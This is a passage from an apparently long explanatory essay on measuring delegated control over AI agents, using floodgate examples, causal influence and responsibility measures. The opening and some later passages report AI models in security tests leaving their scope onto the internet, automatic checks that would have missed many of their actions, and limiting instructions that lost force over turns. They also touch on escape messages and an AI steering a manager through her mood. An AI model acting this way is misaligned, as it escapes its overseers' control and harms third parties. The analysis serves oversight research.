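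Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The models pursued only the flag and never tried to hide what they had done. They ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. The automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because its run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

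### Regret over a successful task

People can object to an agent's actions even when nothing goes wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks included finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule, and emailing a professor.

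The students were happy to let the agent search files or plan their time, but not to let it send the email unchecked. For the email, they rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their trust in it at 3.10, the sharpest drop of any task. Choosing the right file for a final assignment had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because the email reached another person and nobody could take it back.

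The paper's term for the students' dissatisfaction is "delegation regret". Students felt it when the agent acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even if they rated the result as successful. They had asked for the task without realising that this would include every step the agent chose. The study was small, and only one task involved sending a message, so something else about emailing a professor could explain part of the result.

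### Five roles for the user

The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which rank agents by the role left to the user, would look like this at the floodgates:

| Level and role | Who does what | At the floodgates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps when asked | The manager moves the gates and asks for summaries of the gauges |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over the agent's work | The manager runs two gates, the AI runs the other two, and she can take over at any time |
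| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences or knowledge | The AI asks whether the village matters more than the beet field, then moves the gates |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user for permission or when it has trouble | The AI asks before it opens any gate fully |
| 5. Observer | The user watches, and can shut the agent down | The manager reads the log and can cut the power |

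Developers choose an agent's level. The same model with the same tools could work at any level, and a very capable agent would be at a low one if it had to consult its user before every action. The level in practice also depends on how people behave. Someone who approves nearly every request, as Claude Code users do, may formally be an approver but is close to being an observer.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, how far an agent is designed to work without its user, from agency, its capacity to carry out intentional actions. A program that can only do sums but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An assistant that has access to email, files and a web browser but regularly stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

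In the security tests, Anthropic was at most an observer, since nobody intervened between actions. That didn't change when a model got out onto the internet, so its level of autonomy stayed the same. But it could now affect real companies as well as a few practice machines, which made the lack of supervision much more dangerous. A scale based only on the user's role would have given the model the same rating before and after.

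### Execution, collaboration, leadership and authority

A survey about AI agents gives another reason to doubt that a single scale is enough. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from finding recipes to supporting someone in emotional distress. Each person judged one use from each of nine areas of life. In written answers, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

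Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation is a combination of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. These can come apart, as some of the earlier examples show:

| Arrangement | Execution: who carries out the steps | Collaboration during the task | Leadership: who chooses the next step | Authority: who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an oracle for every chess move | The player | At every move | The oracle | The player |
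| Software that runs the manager's own gate schedule | The software | None | The manager | The manager |
| Live control of the gates while the manager watches | The AI | None | The AI | The manager |

Delegated control depends much more on who leads, and on whether anyone uses their authority, than on how much the machine does. The chess player does all the physical work but delegates more control than the manager with her own schedule, because the oracle decides how the game goes, while the manager has decided everything and delegates only the work.

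The survey measured what people say they want from agents, not how they use them. Respondents who wanted more AI leadership also tended to want more automation, so the parts of delegation may often increase together in practice. If they do, the five roles would still be a reasonable summary for many products.

Authority is the hardest part to judge from a description because it depends on how the AI responds when someone exercises it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions, adding a user message that limited the model to the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when it acted immediately after reading the message, 55% of the time after one intervening turn of its own activity, and 40% after three. Without the message, it never stopped. The original prompts contained no such limit, so the test doesn't show how well one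 would have worked from the start. But if a reminder can lose more than half its effect in three turns, an instruction at the beginning of a 1,900-action run may give the asker little control by the end.

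## Measuring delegation by causal influence

We can measure how much control any type of query delegates by the causal influence of its answer, which is how much the outcome would vary if someone varied only the answer. Anthropic used the same method when it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with one message added. Everything before that message stayed the same, so Anthropic could tell what difference the message made. For the four floodgates, we can calculate causal influence exactly, and it depends on how the manager uses an answer, regardless of the query type. But it is a poor measure of danger because it ignores how bad each outcome would be.

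### Correlation and intervention

Suppose the manager's log shows that she opened gate 3 every time the AI recommended it. She may have been following the AI, or she may have read the same gauge and reached the same conclusion, in which case she would have opened the gate anyway. Another year of the same log wouldn't show which, because the entries would be the same either way.

An intervention would show whether the AI's recommendation influences the manager's decision. On randomly chosen days, someone replaces the recommendation with a random gate, and the manager, who doesn't know about the swap, acts as usual. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare this kind of test to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. The random recommendation's effect can be traced because it is unrelated to the rain, just as dye can be traced because the river doesn't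 normally contain any. The pension experiment in South Korea used the same method when it gave savers one of two recommendations at random.

Correlation can even rank something that has no effect above a real cause. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) describes an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the weather and on advertising. Warm weather also makes people wear shorts. Counting shorts gives the owner 0.56 bits of information about sales, while knowing whether the shop is advertising gives 0.41 bits. But controlling what people wore wouldn't change sales, so shorts have a causal influence of 0 bits, while advertising still has 0.41 bits.

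### Two measures of influence

The simpler measure is the average causal effect, which is the change in an outcome's probability when someone changes the cause. For the floodgates it could be

$$P(\text{gate 3 opens} \mid do(\text{answer}=3)) - P(\text{gate 3 opens} \mid do(\text{answer}=1))$$

where "do" means that someone set the answer by hand. If gate 3 opens 60% of the time after the answer "3" and 10% of the time after the answer "1", the effect is 50 percentage points.

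That compares only two answers. Ay and Polani's measure covers all of them at once, in bits:

$$I(A \to G) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_g p(g \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(g \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(g \mid do(a'))}$$

Here $a$ is an answer, $p(a)$ is how often it comes up, and $g$ is the gate that opens. The result is the uncertainty about which gate will open, minus the average uncertainty that remains once someone has set the answer.

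*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes influence as the effect of cutting a wire. If a wire carries the AI's answers to the manager, cutting it means feeding her end with answers taken at random from other days. Each gate then comes up as often as before, but never because of what the AI said today. The influence measures how far the system's behaviour with the wire cut differs from its behaviour with the wire intact. When only the answer and chance affect the gate, this gives the same number of bits as Ay and Polani's formula.

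An AI can have different amounts of influence in two systems with identical logs. In an example adapted from Ay and Polani, the managers of a northern and a southern office each choose between two gates. Each gets advice from an AI and from a deputy, who reads the same gauge as the AI and always agrees with it. The northern manager always follows the AI's advice. The southern manager follows the advice when the AI and the deputy agree, and would toss a coin if they disagreed. In both logs, the chosen gate always matches the AI's advice. But if someone fixes the deputy's advice and varies the AI's at random, the AI has an influence of 1 bit in the north and 0.31 bits in the south.

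Better records of behaviour would therefore help only up to a point. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes a platform that would log every time a user edits or rejects an AI's contribution or goes back to doing the task by hand. The log would show how often people take back control, but it couldn't distinguish the northern office from the southern one, where nobody has ever had a reason to take it back.

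### One recommendation, four gates

Suppose the AI recommends one of the four gates at random. The manager follows the recommendation with probability *c*, and otherwise picks one of the four gates at random, possibly the one the AI recommended. The values of *c* below are assumptions.

If *c* is 0.5, the recommended gate opens 62.5% of the time, because she follows the advice half the time and picks the same gate by luck in a quarter of the other cases. Each other gate opens 12.5% of the time. That leaves 1.55 bits of uncertainty about which gate will open. Without knowing the answer there would be 2 bits, so the answer's influence is 0.45 bits.

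| Assumed chance of following the advice (*c*) | Chance that the recommended gate opens | Change in probability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 points | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 44% | 25 points | 0.12 bits |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50 points | 0.45 bits |
| 0.75 | 81% | 75 points | 1.01 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 100 points | 2 bits |

The change in probability is how much more often a gate opens when the AI recommends it than when the AI recommends a different one. It always equals *c*, while the number of bits rises slowly at first and then quickly as *c* increases. A manager who goes from following three quarters of the advice to following all of it roughly doubles the AI's influence in bits. A manager who always opens the next gate along from the recommended one would also give the AI 2 bits, although her adherence is zero.

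Real values of *c* may be low. In the sepsis experiment, the rise in the share of physicians who chose the recommended treatment fits a *c* of about 0.2, if we ignore those who adapted the advice. In the floodgate example, a *c* of 0.2 would give the AI only 0.08 bits of causal influence.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses a similar calculation to find the human's share of an outcome. The share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know the machine's output, divided by the total uncertainty. The manager's share would be 77% when *c* is 0.5, 50% when it is 0.75, and zero when it is 1. Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system whose operator always makes the final decision. They concluded that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, and that policies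 of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading.

Their measure can also overstate the human's share. It counts every departure from the AI's advice as the manager's contribution, so she gets 77% for drawing lots half the time. It can understate the share too, because it relies on observation. An expert who ignored the AI but always reached the same conclusion would get zero. The measure also describes an average over many uses. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds separate measures for a single past event, which would be more useful to someone investigating yesterday's flood.

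### When a forecast outranks a recommendation

The formula for influence contains the answers and what happens after each of them, but not the type of query. We can therefore compare different types directly, as long as we say how the manager uses each one:

| Query | Assumed use | Influence on the choice of gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the water level | The manager opens gate 3 if the level is above a red line, and gate 1 otherwise | 1 bit |
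| Counterfactual forecast | A script opens whichever gate has the lowest damage estimate | 2 bits |
| Recommendation | The manager follows it with chance 0.5 | 0.45 bits |
| Code that opens one gate | The manager runs it with chance 0.5, and otherwise picks a gate at random | 0.45 bits |

This assumes that the reported level is equally likely to be above or below the line, and that each gate is equally likely to have the lowest estimate. Under these assumptions, the forecast has more than four times as much influence as the recommendation, and the lookup has more than twice as much. The usual order would rank both below the recommendation.

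Different assumptions would restore the usual order. If the manager read the four estimates and acted on them only a quarter of the time, the forecast would have 0.12 bits, less than the recommendation. Because the order depends on the assumed values of *c*, it reflects habits and procedures rather than the query types themselves. It could still be a useful guide if people usually followed code more closely than recommendations, and recommendations more closely than forecasts, but we would need to measure that.

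An AI can influence a decision without recommending anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, argues that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it presents the trade-offs. Suppose the AI sends the manager a shortlist of two gates, chosen at random, and she picks one by tossing a coin. The shortlist has 1 bit of influence, about as much as a recommendation she follows three quarters of the time.

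If she has firm preferences and always picks the gate she likes better, the influence rises to 1.46 bits, because the shortlist then fully determines which gate opens. She can never end up with her least favourite gate, though, because every shortlist contains a gate she prefers to it.

### Three decisions in a row

Suppose the manager has to open one of the four gates at three different times. A plan names one gate for each time, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible plans, or 6 bits. If she carries out the plan by hand, and we assume she has an independent 0.5 chance of following each step, the plan's influence is 1.35 bits. The plan's influence is the full 6 bits if a script runs it automatically.

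Suppose instead that the manager approves a policy, and a gauge gives a yes-or-no reading after each of the first two decisions. The policy needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 instructions of 2 bits each, or 14 bits in total, so there are 16,384 possible policies. A single run uses only three of the seven instructions, so the AI still chooses 6 bits' worth of gate movements. She approves all 14 bits without knowing which instructions will take effect.

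When we compare only runs with the same readings, the policy has 6 bits of influence, the same as the automatic plan. It seems to have less if we look only at which gates opened. If each reading is equally likely to be yes or no, and all policies are equally likely, its influence on the sequence of gates is about 4.4 bits. The rest depends on the river, because the readings determine which instructions apply, and the manager hasn't kept any of this control.

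The number of bits therefore measures how many gate movements the AI chose, but not how well they suited the river. To judge that, we would have to look at a different outcome, such as which land flooded.

### Dials and switches

The closest philosophical account comes from a dispute in biology. Cells need both DNA and the enzyme RNA polymerase to make RNA, and philosophers disagree about whether DNA is a special kind of cause. *What is Causal Specificity About* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) explains that James Woodward compared such causes to the controls of a radio. The on/off switch affects whether the radio plays, but the dial gives fine control over which station it plays. Woodward calls a cause more specific the closer its settings come to matching the possible effects one to one. DNA is like the dial, because different sequences produce different RNA molecules, and the enzyme is more like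 the switch.

In the floodgate example, the AI's recommendation can select any of four options, but if the manager has already chosen a gate and asks only for permission to open it, the AI can select only between opening that gate and leaving it closed.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring specificity as the information that interventions on a cause provide about its effect, which is essentially the calculation we used for the gates. Ferreira Ruiz objects that specificity combines two independent things. One is repertoire, the number of settings and effects. The other is connectedness, how tightly each setting is tied to one effect. Very different arrangements can therefore get the same score:

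| Arrangement | Influence |
|---|---|
| The AI says whether to open a gate, and the manager always obeys | 1 bit |
| The AI chooses among four messages, two of which make the manager open the gate and two of which make her leave it shut | 1 bit |
| The AI chooses a side of the river, and the manager picks one of the two gates there at random | 1 bit |
| The AI recommends one of four gates, and the manager follows with an assumed chance of 0.75 | 1.01 bits |

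Delegated control has the same problem. Someone who wants to reduce the AI's influence in the last arrangement could shorten the list of gates or make the manager more sceptical, but the score of 1.01 bits doesn't show which would help more. It is more informative to report the range of outcomes and the adherence separately, with the number of bits as a summary of both.

Griffiths and colleagues also showed that specificity has no definite value until someone assigns probabilities to the settings of the cause, and this choice can affect the conclusions drawn. They used their measure to argue that splicing factors, which help determine the final RNA sequence, can be nearly as specific as DNA. Marcel Weber used the same measure to argue that DNA is always more specific. Ferreira Ruiz attributes the disagreement partly to whether one counts all possible variation or a smaller range, such as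 the variation that actually occurs.

### What an average can hide

Anyone ranking AI answers faces the same choice. Suppose the AI has recommended gate 1 every day for a year and the manager has always opened it. The AI's influence is zero if measured over the answers it actually gives, since they never vary, but 2 bits if measured over the answers it could give.

Janzing and colleagues call these factual and potential influence. They prefer factual influence, partly because the effects of rare settings are hard to estimate from limited data. Factual influence is a sensible choice for explaining what usually happens, but potential influence is better for measuring delegated control, because the manager needs to know what would happen if the AI's answers changed.

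Factual influence can be close to zero even when a rare answer has severe consequences. If the AI recommends gate 4 once in 1,000 days and gate 1 on all the others, and the manager always obeys, its factual influence is about 0.011 bits. If opening gate 4 floods the village, that one answer matters far more than the other 999. The escape message that the counterfactual oracle is meant to prevent is an extreme example.

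Averaging over the manager's circumstances can also hide influence. Suppose she must open one of two gates, and she follows the AI's recommendation when she is in a good mood and does the opposite when she is in a bad one. If both moods are equally common, each gate opens half the time whatever the AI recommends, so both measures give zero. Yet on any given day the recommendation determines which gate opens. Janzing and colleagues use the same structure to argue that a measure must take the other cause into account, in this case her mood. Such a measure would give 1 bit here. The difference matters if the AI can judge her mood from how she types, because it could then control which gate opens.

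### Stakes and review

The number of bits depends on how many outcomes the AI can choose between, not on how much those outcomes matter. An AI that chooses 20 on/off settings for the control-room display has 20 bits of influence, since the settings can combine in about a million ways, while an AI that decides whether to evacuate the village has only one.

We can multiply a change in probability by the damage to get the change in expected damage. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) argues that the average causal effect is not a suitable measure of control and uses a measure in bits instead, but that measure does not depend on the damage. Suppose gate 4 would flood the village and cause £40 million of damage, while each other gate would cause £1 million. If we assume a 0.5 chance that the manager follows the advice, recommending gate 4 instead of gate 1 raises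 the expected damage by 0.5 × £39 million, or £19.5 million. The influence is 0.45 bits, and it would also be 0.45 bits if all four gates led to empty fields.

Simoes and colleagues use a version of the measure that compares the uncertainty about the outcome before and after someone sets the cause. They proved that the difference can be zero even when the cause has an effect. For example, if setting the answer raises the chance that a village floods from 10% to 90%, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits both before and after.

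Reviewing the answers can change the danger much more than the number of bits. Compare two managers who receive a random recommendation for one of the four gates:

| | Careful reviewer | Casual follower |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Follows advice to open gates 1 to 3, but rejects 90% of recommendations to open gate 4 and picks another gate at random | Follows any advice with chance 0.83, and otherwise picks any gate at random |
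| Influence of the AI's answer | 1.24 bits | About 1.24 bits |
| Chance that gate 4 opens when the AI recommends it | 10% | 87% |
| Chance that gate 1 opens when the AI recommends it | 100% | 87% |

The careful reviewer cuts the AI's harmful influence by 90% and keeps all of its useful influence. The casual follower reduces both by much less than 90%. A single figure in bits doesn't distinguish the two managers, so harmful and useful influence need separate measurements.

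The 90% is also an assumption, and probably optimistic for some kinds of review. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer of the dangerous commands in Claude Code. If the AI can make ten independent attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one harmful answer gets past even the careful reviewer.

For high-stakes decisions, we should measure the worst result that any available answer could cause, after allowing for review. Performative power doesn't measure this because it averages the effect over people. The worst case is harder to calculate than the average because someone has to consider every possible answer, which is easy when there are four gates to choose from but impossible when an AI can write any text.

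### Who chose the goal

Influence measures how much an answer affects the outcome, but not where the answer came from. Suppose opening gate 1 or 2 would spare the village, and opening gate 3 or 4 would spare the beet field. The manager is equally likely to want either. She tells the AI which to protect, it names one of the two suitable gates at random, and a motor opens that gate. The answer has 2 bits of influence, one from the manager's instruction and one from the AI's random choice.

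The answer would also have 2 bits if she named the gate herself and the AI only passed her choice to the motor, though she would then have delegated almost nothing. It would still have 2 bits if the AI ignored her and chose among all four gates, in which case she would have delegated everything. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that many measures of influence, including that of Janzing and colleagues, don't separate what a cause passes on from what it adds.

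Counting only what the AI adds may not fix this, because it can miss the influence of training. If the AI follows a fixed rule, we can trace its answer entirely to the rule, the gauge and the manager's request, so the AI may seem to add nothing. Yet the rule may rank beet fields above villages because of how a company trained the AI.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat an AI's answers as neutral information may adopt the values in them without realising it. If the manager asks only for "the best gate", the AI has to decide what "best" means. She could make that decision herself by stating her priorities, or by asking for the expected damage to the village and the field separately. Either approach would make the goal more clearly hers, though the answer might still influence her choice of gate just as much.

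## Measuring delegation by counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI's answer, whereas causal influence compares the different answers the AI could give. Counterfactual impact is a natural measure of what an AI contributed, but it depends heavily on the alternative we choose for comparison and on who else was ready to help, so an AI can fully control a decision and still have no counterfactual impact on it.

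Suppose the river manager would have opened gate 3 with probability 0.6 without advice. The AI recommends gate 3 and she obeys, so its impact on whether gate 3 opens is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. But she would have opened any gate it named, so it had complete power over the choice. If her probability of opening gate 4 without advice was 0.05, recommending gate 4 would have had an impact of 0.95, even though she would have been just as obedient.

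The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a similar case, in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment and the soldiers obey the senior officer. If the major had kept quiet, they would have advanced on the sergeant's order, so the major's order had no counterfactual impact. But if he had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. The example helped lead David Lewis to revise his 1973 theory that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. His later theory treats causation as influence, so the major caused the advance and the sergeant did not.

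### Choosing a baseline

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. Suppose Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop without a cake, but it made no difference to her health compared with paying for the same cake.

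An AI's answer has at least four possible baselines: no answer, the asker's own judgement, another source, and a different answer from the same system. The first two can differ a lot, because someone who expected an answer may not have prepared to do without one.

To see how much the baseline matters, imagine three nights on which gate 3 opens at 3 a.m.:

- **Lookup:** The AI reports that the river is above the red line. The manager's standing orders are to open gate 3 if it is, and gate 1 otherwise.
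- **Recommendation:** The AI recommends gate 3, and the manager obeys.
- **Policy:** The AI controls the gates while the manager sleeps, and it opens gate 3.

The table gives the AI's impact on the opening of gate 3, using assumed figures:

| Baseline | Lookup | Recommendation | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer, because the system fails at the last minute | 0 (the orders treat a missing reading as high) | 0.5 (she guesses in a hurry) | 1 (the gates stay shut) |
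| Her own judgement, planned in advance | 0 (she reads a gauge painted on the wall) | 0.4 (she would probably have chosen gate 3) | 0.2 (she stays up and usually does the same) |
| Another source | 0.5 (the next gauge upstream often reads lower) | 0.1 (a rival AI usually agrees) | 0.3 (a rival AI sometimes opens another gate) |
| A different answer from the same system | 1 (a low reading would have opened gate 1) | 1 (she would have opened another gate) | 1 (the AI would have opened another gate) |

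The three types rank in the usual order when the baseline is no answer. The recommendation has the most impact when the baseline is her own judgement, and the lookup has the most when it is another source. All three tie when the baseline is a different answer, because the system's output determined which gate opened each night. This last comparison measures causal influence. The order in the other rows could be almost anything with different figures, so a claim about an AI's impact means little without a stated baseline.

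For a policy, we also have to decide when the alternative begins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares several baselines for AI agents meant to avoid unwanted side effects, including a world in which the agent never acted and one in which it skipped only its latest action. Suppose the AI shuts gate 2 on Monday, which puts the village in danger, and opens gate 3 on Tuesday in time to save it. The AI saved the village compared with doing nothing on Tuesday, but it had no impact on the village compared with never having acted, because the village would have stayed dry anyway.

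### Estimating what people would have done themselves

The asker's own judgement is often the most relevant baseline, but it is hard to observe once she has used the AI. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from recordings of people working on a computer. For each step done with AI help, a language model substitutes the steps an average person would have needed without that help. If the whole task would have taken *m* steps without AI and actually took *n*, the score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so someone who used six steps instead of ten would score 0.4.

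Forty freelance developers built web applications with AI tools in a test of the score. Those with a one-hour limit scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours. This fits earlier evidence that people rely more on tools under time pressure. The share of AI-written code that developers kept did not differ significantly between the groups.

The baseline is an average user, so the score can be wrong for a particular person. If an expert could have done the ten-step task in seven steps, the AI saved her only one step, or 14%. The score can also be high even for a developer who makes every design decision herself, because it measures work saved.

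### Two assistants with the same plan

Suppose two AI assistants send the manager the same plan, and she would have carried it out on the advice of either one. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If we remove one assistant's answer, she still has the other's, so neither answer has any impact by itself, even though she would have no plan if we removed both.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the problem with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped to cause it. Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before this one made the difference. If the smallest such number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is

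$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six majority voters would already be decisive and would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The same formula works for AI assistants that all recommend the same plan:

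| When the manager carries out the plan | Impact of each assistant | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| If her only assistant recommends it | 1 | 1 |
| If either of two assistants recommends it | 0 | 1/2 |
| If both of two assistants recommend it | 1 | 1 |
| If any of five assistants recommends it | 0 | 1/5 |
| If at least two of three assistants recommend it | 0 | 1/2 |

The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because the formula measures how close each answer came to being decisive rather than dividing a fixed amount of credit. When the manager requires both assistants to agree, either could have stopped the plan alone, so each is fully responsible.

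Overdetermination complicates how AI companies assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. One threshold is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

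According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, several companies have recently begun to compare their models with competitors' models. Suppose three companies each release a model that could help a novice build a weapon. Each model adds a serious risk compared with 2021 but no risk compared with a world that already has the other two, so all three companies could truthfully report no marginal risk. If a novice had used all three models and any one would have been enough, each model's degree of responsibility would be 1/3.

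The risk can also grow gradually. If each new model raises the chance of an attack by one percentage point over the previous one, ten releases raise it by ten points, even though no company reports an increase of more than one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in total risk this way.

### A second source in reserve

Suppose instead that one assistant recommends gate 3 at noon, and the other is set to stay silent unless the first fails. The manager opens gate 3. Without the first assistant, the second would have recommended the same gate at 12:05, so the first had no impact on whether the gate opened, even though the manager acted on its advice. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a backup can.

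We could define the outcome more precisely, as gate 3 opening at noon rather than five minutes later. The first assistant would then have an impact on the timing, which might matter in a flood. Lewis doubted that this works as a general solution, because it turns too many things into causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death.

His 1973 theory instead traced causation through the chain of events. Once the manager has her hand on the lever, the backup is already off, so the gate's opening depends on her hand, which is there because of the first recommendation. But this fails if the backup is still running and would open the gate at 12:05 if it were still shut, because then the opening doesn't depend on her hand either.

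More recent definitions hold the backup system fixed at what it actually did, which was not to open the gate. If we then take away the first recommendation, the gate stays shut, so that recommendation was a cause. The backup was not a cause, because the gate still opens without it when the first recommendation is held fixed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simpler version of this approach than Halpern's earlier work with Judea Pearl.

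In cases like this, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the backup 0 and the first assistant either 1 or 1/2. The first assistant gets 1 if we may imagine that the backup fails to act when needed. If we rule that out as unrealistic, we have to imagine removing the backup, which counts as one extra change and gives 1/2. Either way, the assistant that the manager followed scores higher than the one in reserve, although neither made a difference to whether the gate opened.

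### What the degree of responsibility leaves out

The formula uses only the smallest number of changes, which can hide large differences between advisers. Suppose the manager opens gate 3 if her senior AI adviser recommends it, or if both junior ones do. All three recommend it. The gate would have stayed shut only if the senior adviser and at least one junior had changed their advice, so the formula gives each adviser 1/2. But the senior adviser belongs to both of the pairs that could have kept the gate shut, and each junior belongs to only one.

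*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the formula for this reason and proposes using the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit within a group. In the floodgate case, we imagine the advisers withdrawing their recommendations one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and count how often each adviser's withdrawal is the one that keeps the gate shut. The senior adviser's withdrawal is decisive in four orders and each junior's in one, so the senior adviser gets 2/3 of the credit and each junior gets 1/6.

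The formula also ignores the size of each contribution. In an example adapted from Chockler and Halpern, one AI releases 900 tonnes of water into a field and another releases 100 tonnes, and either amount alone would have flooded it. The formula gives each AI 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, which would give 0.9 and 0.1, but someone then has to decide what to weigh, and pieces of advice are harder to compare than tonnes of water.

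A company may still be liable even if its AI has a low degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard principle of American law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because someone else also caused the damage.

The formula's most serious gap as a measure of delegation is that it covers only one outcome and leaves out the others an AI could have chosen. If the manager always obeys her only assistant and would otherwise leave every gate shut, the assistant's degree of responsibility for a gate opening is 1, whether it could choose among two gates or 200.

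### What a trial with a no-answer group can show

To measure the impact of an answer on one person, we would need to see what she does with it and what she does without it, at the same moment. We can observe only one of these, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking her again later doesn't solve it, because she may remember the first answer or her situation may have changed.

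A trial avoids the problem by comparing groups. Researchers randomly give some people the answer and others nothing, then subtract the average results:

$$\text{average impact} = \mathbb{E}(Y_{\text{answer}}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{\text{no answer}})$$

$Y$ is 1 if a person opens gate 3 and 0 otherwise. Because the assignment is random, the group that got no answer shows roughly what the other group would have done without one.

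Suppose 70% of managers open gate 3 when the AI recommends it, and 50% do so with no answer. The average impact is 20 percentage points. But very different groups of managers could produce these figures:

| What a manager would do | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Open gate 3 with or without the answer | 50% | 20% |
| Open gate 3 only with the answer | 20% | 50% |
| Open gate 3 only without the answer | 0% | 30% |
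| Leave gate 3 shut either way | 30% | 0% |

The answer changes what 20% of managers do in group A and 80% in group B, but many in group B act against the advice and offset others who follow it. The trial can't distinguish the two groups. It shows only that between 20% and 50% of managers open gate 3 *because of* the answer.

For a manager who received the answer and opened gate 3, the chance that she would have left it shut without the answer is 29% (20/70) in group A and 71% (50/70) in group B. Tian and Pearl (2013) derived bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* and showed that extra assumptions can narrow them to a single figure. If we assume, for example, that the recommendation never deters anyone from opening gate 3, the figure is 29%, though this is still only the chance that the answer made a difference to her.

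Studies of the weight of advice record a person's first choice before showing her the advice, but this only partly shows what she would have done without it. She might have changed her mind anyway, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first choice already matches the AI's advice.

Holland's other solution is to assume that the same thing would happen again under the same conditions. That can work well for software because, unlike a person, it can be copied. The manager could run a log-deleting script on one copy of a folder, leave another copy alone, and compare them. Anthropic's replays of its models came close to this, although the models could behave differently from one replay to the next.

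A no-answer group may not be a true no-answer baseline either. If its members can open another chatbot, some will, and the trial then partly compares one AI with another. As more people use AI, a product's measured impact in such trials could shrink even if people follow its advice as closely as before.

### What the AI added and what the manager handed over

Impact is the better measure for deciding whether an AI is worth having. If the manager would have opened the same gates without it, she is paying for advice she doesn't need. Impact also suits a company that wants to know whether its model would help a novice build a weapon, as long as the company chooses the baseline carefully.

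Influence is better than impact for measuring how much control she has handed over. Suppose she installs a backup that would have recommended gate 3 if the first AI had made no recommendation. The first AI's impact falls from 0.4 to zero, but she has delegated just as much as before, because she still opens whichever gate it recommends. If an update changes the first AI's recommendations, the backup won't protect her, since it makes a recommendation only when the first AI doesn't.

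A defender of the impact measure could object that influence counts answers an AI would never give. An accountant would copy any number on her calculator's display, so the calculator has complete influence over what she writes. People don't worry about this, because a working calculator shows only the correct number.

The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how far she can trust the calculator. She has still handed over the arithmetic, and the calculator's reliability makes that safe. An AI's answers are less predictable, since just rewording a question can change them.

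An answer can also have a large impact while giving the AI very little choice. If nobody else could factor an RSA key, the correct factors would make a secret message readable, but the AI could choose only whether to provide them.
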